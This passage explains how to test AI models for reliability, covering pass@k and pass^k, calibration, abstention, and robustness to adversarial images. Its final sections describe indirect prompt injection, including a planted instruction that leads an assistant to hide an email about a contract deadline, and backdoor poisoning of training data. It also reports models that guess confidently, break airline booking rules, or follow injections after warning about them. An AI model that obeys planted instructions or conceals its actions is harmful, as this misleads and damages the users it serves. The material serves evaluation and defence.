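pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is

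pass^k = p^k

To score a whole benchmark, the tester calculates pass@k and pass^k for each task and averages each measure across the tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024. Pass@k suits code generation because a programmer can ask for five versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. A customer asking for a refund gets only one answer, so customer service needs the consistency that pass^k measures.

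Rabanser and colleagues also use an outcome-consistency score. If a model solves task t in a share pₜ of its runs, the score is the average over all tasks of

(2pₜ − 1)²

The score is based on the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the model solves the task. This variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task the model solves 80% of the time scores 0.6², or 0.36. A task it solves half the time scores 0, and one it always solves or always fails scores 1.

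To see how the measures differ, take two invented agents that both succeed on 60% of all attempts.

| Measure | Always solves the same 60% of tasks | Solves each task 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The agent in the middle column is easier to manage, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those tasks to someone else. A traditional classifier behaves like this agent. It always gives the same answer to the same input, so its accuracy, pass@k and pass^k are equal.

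If a lender processes each application once, it can compare models on accuracy per attempt, because the expected number of mistakes depends only on that. A model that is right 95% of the time makes half as many mistakes as one that is right 90% of the time. The pass^k score, which is the chance that a model gets the same task right in all k attempts, matters more when the same job comes up every day or when inconsistency itself does harm. For example, an airline would have trouble explaining why it refunded one passenger and refused another in the same position.

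Outcome consistency can mislead in two ways. An agent that fails a task on every run gets a perfect score for it. GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the agents in *DMAIC-Bench*, failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks of one type, so it has perfect outcome consistency on them and no gap between pass@3 and pass^3. The score also comes out too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because some tasks would have the same result four or five times by luck.

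With capable models, pass@k and pass^k can rank the candidates in opposite orders. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks that involve changing stored records, with 20 attempts at each. These are three of its results, in percent:

| Model | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86.8 | 22.0 |

GPT-5.6-sol solved the fewest tasks at least once but was the most dependable of the three. GPT-6 Astra came fifth in average success, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. If Astra had a 58.3% chance of solving each task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, so most of its successes must have come from tasks it solved nearly every time. The benchmark estimates pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. This slightly overestimates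 reliability, since a task solved in 19 of 20 runs still adds 0.36.

### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, in which a general assistant must browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors.

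The team's main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose a lot. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Besides outcome consistency, the team measured whether an agent worked the same way each time. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, and on GAIA the amount of computing used for the same task varied widely. Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, were generally more reliable than similar models that don't, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

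The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is an average of how much outcomes, the sequence of actions and the use of resources stay the same. Whether the agent gets the same result each time therefore makes up only a ninth of the total. A customer who gets the right refund won't care what order the agent looked up the records in, though an auditor might. The robustness part had little room to rise because most models already scored near the top on two of its three tests.

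The consistency formula can also give a model a lower score after it improves. A model that goes from solving a task 10% of the time to 50% drops from 0.64 to 0 on outcome consistency, although its pass^5 rises from almost zero to 3%. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task, and both explanations could be true.

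The study's findings on confidence were better. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Recent models' stated confidence matched their actual success rates much more closely than older models' did, and Claude models did especially well. (The next section explains how to calculate this match, called calibration.) But a well-calibrated agent may still not help anyone decide which answers to check. If it succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task, its confidence is right on average but doesn't distinguish successes from failures. Models generally got better at making that distinction on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

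The safety evaluation used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. A skipped check counted as a violation even if the caller turned out to be the right person. Recent leading models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare.

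The safety score is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does one that commits the most severe violations (severity 1) in 2.5% of tasks. Few companies would consider these agents equally safe. The researchers keep safety out of the overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters. For the same reason, it is probably better to look at the rate and severity of violations separately.

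The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. The team ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results, so a different scaffold might change the results. They set the temperature to zero where possible, which probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings many developers use. GPT-4o, which served as a judge, can also make mistakes. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are at least six months old, and the study includes no traditional system for comparison.

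Flawed tasks can distort such a study too. When the researchers removed the 24 flawed airline tasks, accuracy rose and calibration improved for nearly all the agents. An agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which suggests the flawed tasks were not the main cause of the variation between runs.

### Humanity's First Exam

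GAIA's tasks take many steps, and a model can go wrong at any of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests whether models are dependable on questions that take most people a few seconds. It contains 544 prompts in text and pictures. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

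The prompts form 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, so it needs 16 right answers. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn, so the results reflect the models themselves and not the software around them.

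The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and each solved every family at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, while Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

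A model's error rate should be lower on ordinary easy questions than on this exam, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models available in mid-2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a reader.

The figures also don't show that people would do better. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models, although at least three of four raters got each original question right. Comparing people with Astra's 92.4% would require asking them all 16 questions in a family, and the same person can't come to a question fresh four times.

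### Are the 16 attempts independent?

It is tempting to work backwards from Astra's 92.4% to its accuracy on a single attempt. If the 16 attempts were independent and equally difficult, the accuracy p would satisfy

p^16 = 0.924, so p = 0.924^(1/16) ≈ 0.995

Astra would then be right 99.5% of the time. But Faisal reports that it was right on only 97.8% of attempts. Independent attempts at that rate would give

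0.978^16 ≈ 0.70

so Astra should have had a perfect record on about 70% of families, not 92.4%. In other words, it should have slipped up somewhere in about 41 of the 136 families, and it did so in about 10.

Astra's errors must therefore cluster. At 97.8% accuracy, Astra averages 0.35 errors per 16 attempts. If all of those errors fall in 7.6% of families, those families average 0.35 / 0.076, or between four and five errors each. If attempts were independent, families with any errors would average only about 1.2.

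The types of error suggest a reason. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%. A model that can't follow a line through a picture will probably fail again on the next attempt and on variants of the picture. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which also suggests a lasting weakness in perception rather than occasional errors.

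Clustering helps a buyer find the weak category and keep the model away from it. But it also makes repeating a question a poor check on the answer, since the model may make the same mistake every time. A tester will learn more from ten different pictures than from ten attempts at one. Raising a published accuracy to the power k is also a bad way to estimate pass^k, and would have put Astra more than 20 points too low here.

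### Does reliability lag behind capability?

An earlier paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), compared early versions of several families of language models with larger versions that developers had also trained to follow instructions. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but they made errors at every level of difficulty, so a user couldn't pick a range of simple tasks and trust the model to do them without checking its answers.

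The title can be misleading, because the newer models also gave more correct answers. They were less reliable in that they rarely declined to answer. Early models often avoided a question, while later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer, which people checking the output often missed. Larger models trained on instructions were steadier when the researchers reworded a question, though some sensitivity to wording remained at every level of difficulty.

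The 2024 finding still holds in the strict sense, because even the best model makes mistakes on questions in Humanity's First Exam that most people find easy. But Astra made no mistakes on most of the question families in a set built from earlier models' failures. A company might now find a range of simple text tasks on which a model's error rate is too low to matter. It would have to show this with its own tasks, because the exam's questions don't represent daily work well.

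Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models have made significant progress on the exam over the last six months. Some of this progress was inevitable because the researchers chose questions that a few mid-2026 models got wrong, which lowered those models' scores but not the scores of later models. But a lead as large as Astra's is hard to explain by selection alone, since the other new models were tested on the same questions.

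*Free to Look, Free to Reason* gives stronger evidence that better models can be more dependable. It ran its two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times on each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. The share solved in all three runs therefore rose by at least 26 points, mostly because Sol was more consistent on cases that Luna could already solve some of the time.

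The Princeton study measured different things and used earlier models, which may be why this result seems to contradict it. Rabanser and colleagues combined many measures, including the order of an agent's actions, while *Free to Look, Free to Reason* counted only whether the diagnosis was right. Reliability is also easier to improve than the range of problems a model can solve once it can solve nearly all of them at least once. On Humanity's First Exam, 12 representative models each solved at least 98.5% of families at least once, so almost any improvement there has to be in reliability.

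Models often fail at tasks they have shown they can do, especially long ones. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to simulate stresses in a structure. Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). The paper also compared single-pass setups with ones that let the model work in more than one pass. Most of the gains from extra passes came from tasks that the model could already solve sometimes and then solved more often. But single-pass setups remained competitive on pass^3, so extra passes don't guarantee more consistent results.

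The claim is weaker as a forecast that more capable models will stay just as erratic, since Sol and Astra are both evidence against that. But progress on short questions may not carry over to long jobs. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, even the best model had a pass^20 below 50%. A company that wants to automate such work without human checks therefore can't assume that a high score on easy questions is enough.

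## Testing whether the model signals its own likely errors

A model that gets one case in ten wrong is much easier to use if its confidence is lower on those cases. A bank or hospital can then accept the confident answers and have people check the rest. A tester can test this by recording a confidence score with every answer and comparing the scores with whether the answers were correct.

### Where the confidence score comes from

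A traditional classifier calculates a probability for every possible label, and its confidence is the probability of the label it picks. The lender's boosted trees produce log-odds of default, which convert directly into a probability. An image network turns its class scores into probabilities with the same formula that language models use for tokens. The formula doesn't guarantee that these probabilities are accurate, and a network can give 99% to labels that are right only 90% of the time.

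A language model has no fixed list of answers, so testers must choose among several kinds of score. They can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, but this measures how likely the model was to write those exact words. "12 March" and "March 12" split the probability between them, so each scores lower than the model's confidence in the date. Some services also withhold token probabilities. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models through a cloud service, and the probability fields came back empty on every call.

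Another method, P(True), is to show the model its own answer in a new chat and ask whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to the "correct" option. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that this score must be rescaled using answers of known quality before it can be treated as the probability of being right.

Testers can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, which works with any service. Or they can ask the same question ten times and use the share of answers that agree as the measure of confidence. This costs ten times as much and misses mistakes that the model repeats on every run. The clustered errors on Google DeepMind's test of easy questions suggest that some models do repeat mistakes this way.

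### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and actual success. To measure it, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. If bin b holds n_b of the N answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

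The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the result yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence adds 0.98 to the Brier sum, while one given with 60% confidence adds 0.36.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The loan example used the same measure, and a coin toss would score 0.5 on it.

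The table shows three invented models that get the same 900 of 1,000 cases right.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every case | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| B | 98% on 700 cases, 71% on 300 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.81 |
| C | 99% on the same 700, 95% on the 300 | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.81 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify errors. B is just as well calibrated, and most of its errors are in the 300 cases with lower confidence. C ranks the cases exactly as B does but is overconfident. A tester with enough labelled cases can correct this by replacing 99% with 98% and 95% with 71%. Rescaling A's scores would not make them useful for finding errors, so a buyer who wants to find errors should look at discrimination first. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so C scores slightly worse than A even though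 C is more useful for finding errors.

ECE also depends on how the tester chooses the bins. If each bin has only a few cases, chance alone makes a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated.

People often judge a language model's confidence from its wording, but wording is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In tests by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the others, but the wording predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). When the researchers removed a key detail from each question, such as which chief it was about, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. They hedged their wrong guesses about as rarely as their wrong answers to complete questions.

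A model can even rate problems as easier when it is more likely to get them wrong. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, yet on average the models rated the problems that contained it as easier. A company that sent an expert only the problems the models rated as hard would have missed many of the added errors.

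### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and the other cases go elsewhere. Suppose a hospital uses model B on 1,000 cases and sets the threshold at 90%. The model answers 700 cases and gets 98% of them right, which leaves 14 errors. The other 300 cases go to people, and the model would have gotten 86 of them wrong.

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, here 70%, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers, here 2%. The hospital needs both figures, because a model can reach a very low selective risk by answering almost nothing. The 300 referred cases include 214 that the model had right, so reviewers spend most of their time on correct answers. The section on safeguards covers how well reviewers catch the errors. With model A, the hospital could only pick 300 cases to refer at random, which would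 leave about 70 errors among the 700 it accepted.

The best threshold depends on what an error costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs L and a referral is worth 0, then answering with probability p of being right is worthwhile when

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

The confidence threshold should be 75% if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much. This rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. If they aren't, the tester can try several thresholds on labelled cases, choose one with an acceptable error rate, and check it on a fairly large set of fresh cases. With only 100 cases, about 70 would pass the threshold and one or two of those would be wrong, which is too few errors to tell a 2% error rate from a 5% one.

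*Score × Decoder* (2026) points out that a score for a language model's answers can rank several candidate answers to one question well and still be unsuitable for deciding which questions to answer. A single threshold works only if a score of 0.8 means roughly the same thing on every question.

A threshold can also stop working when the questions change. Moon rescaled P(True) on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and then used it to decide which questions to answer in another set, PopQA. At a 75% threshold, this scored worse than letting the models reply "I abstain". Even when Moon rescaled P(True) on the test questions themselves, its advantage was uncertain at 75%, though clear at 50%.

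### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into sets of possible answers with a known error rate. Suppose each X-ray has one correct finding, and a hospital wants sets that contain it at least 90% of the time.

1. The hospital sets aside 99 labelled X-rays that played no part in training.
2. For each one, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct finding. A high score means the model did badly.
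3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off, q. In general, with n cases and an allowed error rate α, it takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new X-ray, it lists every finding whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is at most q.

If q is 0.85, the set includes every finding with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns an X-ray 60% for pneumonia, 25% for tuberculosis and less than 15% for everything else, the set is {pneumonia, tuberculosis}. The hospital might accept the model's finding when the set contains only one, and send all other X-rays to a radiologist.

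The guarantee is

P(correct finding is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds because the score of a new X-ray from the same source, ranked with the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set contains the X-ray's correct finding.

This argument holds however good or bad the model is. A weak model also meets the guarantee, but with larger sets, so a hospital comparing a foundation model with a traditional one should compare the size of their sets. The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. If nine patients in ten are adults, coverage of 93% for adults and 63% for children still averages 90%. Sets with a single finding may also be right less than 90% of the time, so the hospital has to check those separately.

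Distribution shift breaks the guarantee for both kinds of model, because a new case is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order. Suppose the hospital calculates q from adults and then starts examining only children. If a quarter of the children's scores are above q, the sets will miss the correct finding 25% of the time instead of 10%. A foundation model may lose less accuracy on the children, but its pretraining can't restore the guarantee. The hospital needs labelled X-rays of children to do that. A lender has a harder problem, because it must wait to learn which new borrowers default, so its labelled cases are always somewhat out of date.

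### Does pretraining improve calibration?

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to be well calibrated after pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*) that if a model gave too much probability to a large group of texts, scaling that probability down would reduce the training error. Pretraining therefore tends to remove such mismatches.

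But a model that is calibrated in this argument's sense can still give false answers. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so one mention gives the model too little information to distinguish the true date from other plausible ones.

Later training can also damage calibration. Moon compared successive training stages of four openly documented models on multiple-choice questions. After preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points wider than at the previous stage.

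Calibration looks far worse on very hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors above 70% for every model tested, all from early 2025 or before, using a version of the measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The exam left out questions that leading models had answered correctly, which makes even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions look overconfident.

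The evidence above doesn't compare foundation models with traditional ones. The comparison on Stanford's health records had no clear winner, because the pretrained model usually ranked patients better but sometimes gave less accurate probabilities. In the Princeton tests, newer agents were better calibrated than older ones, but that doesn't show how they compare with boosted trees. A buyer should rescale both models' probabilities on the same recent local cases, then compare their Brier scores and AUROC on later ones.

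### How often do language models decline to answer?

A traditional classifier withholds a prediction only when someone has set a confidence threshold. A language model can also output "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, but it may fail to do so when it should.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested this with questions about public services. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write 22,066 questions, with expected answers, from pages of the UK government's website. They tested 11 models, seven on 7,355 of the questions and the four they accessed as ChatGPT on only 500.

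Without example answers in the prompt, the models declined to answer between 0% and 1.37% of the questions. Even these figures may be too high, because the software that detected abstentions wrongly counted about 0.67% of valid answers as abstentions. Only Kimi-K2-Instruct, at 1.37%, clearly exceeded that error rate.

The models' answers agreed fairly well with the expected ones, with average scores between 0.75 and 0.87 out of 1, but quality varied a lot from question to question. In one example from Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could lead someone to waste money on a court case.

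The test can't show how many questions the models should have declined, because every question had an answer on the government's website. A small model marked each reply against one expected answer, so it could penalize extra information that was true. The result is still worrying for a public service, because a model that almost never declines gives users no warning about its worst answers. The Open Data Institute calls for more openness about uncertainty.

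Abstention rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-OSS-20B declined 0.22% of the public-service questions but 55.93% of those in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge. On the same benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a suitable description 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined far more often, so it gave false descriptions on 30% of the questions, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

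In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) counted wrong answers and abstentions separately on 6,000 specialist questions. They told each model to answer only if it was confident. Their index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always declines scores 0. Only three of 36 models scored above 0. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions for three of the models, calculated from the published rates.

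| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 |

Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. It was 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Haiku. Haiku made fewer errors mainly because it answered fewer questions. When the models gave an answer that was clearly right or wrong, both were right a little over 40% of the time. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, Haiku does less net harm. If it does half as much, GPT-5 is clearly better.

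These models are more than a year old, but some newer ones still guess. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report by the developers of a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a similar test that included three frontier models. Two of them guessed on almost every question they couldn't answer correctly, whereas the Jais 3 models mostly abstained.

### Does scoring only correct answers reward guessing?

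Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models is one reason they keep guessing when they don't know the answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can never lower the score and sometimes raises it. Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reports that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

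On Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark, GPT-5 declined 13.3% of questions that tested its memory for facts, while OpenAI's older o3 declined 1.9%, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted and o3 on 58.2%. Over all the questions, GPT-5 was therefore right on about 56% and wrong on about 31%, while o3 was right on about 57% and wrong on about 41%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o3 above GPT-5, even though o3 made about ten more errors per hundred questions.

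Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. A developer judged on accuracy would reject this safeguard. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, for example that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. With such rules, the safeguard improved every model's score.

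Moon replies that models may not follow the stated rule. In tests of small open models, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have produced more abstentions, lowered the rate by 0.8 points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that an answer was correct. So a high abstention rate may reflect the wording of the prompt more than any judgement about risk.

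The four leading models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the threshold rose, so part of this weakness may be limited to small models. But they were still overconfident, since at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by never answering.

The argument about incentives concerns how developers train and select models, so Moon's results don't refute it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which the model Qwen3-8B was trained with the same reward for admitting uncertainty as for a right answer. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. This supports the view that rewards affect how often models guess, but the experiment changed the training reward itself. A new scoring rule on a public benchmark would influence models less directly.

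Benchmarks may be only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers, so models trained on their ratings would still learn to sound confident even if the benchmarks changed. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that new scoring rules need accurate answer keys, because a model that sensibly declines a faulty question scores lower than one that repeats the key's mistake. It recommends publishing the abstention rate and a measure such as the Brier score alongside accuracy.

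Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so their proposed tests differ from everyday use. This difference matters less to a company that knows roughly what a wrong answer costs it, because the company can apply the threshold in its own software. It can do this with a confidence score that it has checked on its own cases, instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction.

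## Testing against deliberate attack

In the tests so far, the hard cases came from chance or circumstance, but an attacker searches for them and keeps trying until one works. A model that gets 99% of ordinary cases right can still fail on most of the cases an attacker prepares. It may also assign high confidence to those wrong answers, so a confidence threshold won't necessarily catch them.

### An old weakness of classifiers

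An adversarial input is one that somebody has designed to make a model fail. For images, researchers usually allow only changes too small to matter to a person. If the model f correctly gives picture x the label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with no colour value changed by more than ε

A common choice for ε is 8/255, which lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8.

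This weakness is older than foundation models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces it to papers from 2013 and 2014, when developers still trained most classifiers for a single task. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph contains about 150,000 colour values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in a network's output. Years of work on defences achieved little. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini said in a 2024 talk that the field had written "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere" (quoted in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025).

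Attackers can also target models that use tabular data, but they control different inputs. A loan applicant can overstate their income but can't easily edit a repayment history held by a credit bureau. The lender should list the fields that applicants control and measure how far changes to those fields alone can move a score. It can run this test on boosted trees and TabPFN.

### CLIP and ImageNet networks under the same attacks

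*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* compares zero-shot CLIP with networks of the same design trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the paper's four pairs of models. The third column averages accuracy over four attacks that the researchers prepared on a different network, and the fourth averages it over two attacks that query the model repeatedly. The last column gives accuracy after the researchers wrote the name of a wrong class on each picture.

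| Model | Ordinary pictures | Prepared on another network | Repeated queries | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9 | 52.9 | 30.2 | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 84.2 | 79.4 | 75.6 | 80.1 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.9 | 63.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 |

CLIP scores about 17 points lower than the ImageNet networks on ordinary pictures, so the drop under attack is more informative than the final score. Attacks that use repeated queries lowered the two CLIP models' scores by 30 and 24 points, but lowered the ImageNet networks' scores by only 17 and 9. Misleading text written on the picture lowered the CLIP models' scores by 37 and 21 points and the ImageNet networks' scores by 7 and 4. The ImageNet networks almost never gave the written label as their answer.

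CLIP showed no such disadvantage against attacks prepared on another network. The CLIP ResNet-50 lost 7 points of accuracy and the ImageNet ResNet-50 lost 24. This may not mean that CLIP is more robust, because the attacks were prepared on a ResNet-152, which probably resembles the ImageNet model more closely than the CLIP one. When the attacker had full access to the network, two of the four attacks cut every model's accuracy to about 2% or less.

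CLIP averaged 11.8 points lower than the ImageNet networks across artificial shifts and attacks combined. But the two groups had similar effective robustness on these benchmark tests, so CLIP's lower ordinary accuracy explains much of the gap.

The comparison shows that broad pretraining didn't protect CLIP against deliberate attack, even though it helped with sketches and unusual photographs. We can't infer from it how a current model would do, because these are small CLIP models from 2021 and nobody had trained either group to resist attack. Public models like CLIP are also at a disadvantage because anyone can download them and prepare an attack with full access, while a hospital can keep its own network private.

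### Instructions hidden in outside text

Boosted trees take in numbers and return a number. An applicant who lies may get the wrong score, but nothing in the application can make the trees perform a different task. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it works on as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow an instruction that a stranger has put in a document.

Researchers call this attack prompt injection, and they call it indirect when the instruction arrives in outside material such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules, but in prompt injection the user may be the victim. For example, if someone asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, a planted instruction might make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

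That example comes from a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

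The contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attacks, which real attackers usually can't. Injections found on ordinary web pages succeed less often. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on such injections. Small models followed them 4.2% of the time, large ones 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed-source ones 0.6%. Some of the low rates came from models that failed to produce any usable output. Some models also warned about an injection and then followed it anyway, so a warning in the reply doesn't prove that the agent resisted.

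Even a low attack success rate matters if an agent reads thousands of messages a day. An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant figure is the attacker's version of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of success would have passed 78.6% within eight tries, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A company should therefore test an agent in the setting where it will work.

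### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, an attacker alters the data a model learns from. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests will probably miss it, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

Traditional models can be poisoned too. For example, attackers can submit false reports to a spam filter that learns from users' reports. But other traditional models learn from data that outsiders have few ways to change, such as a lender's own loan records. Developers of foundation models collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

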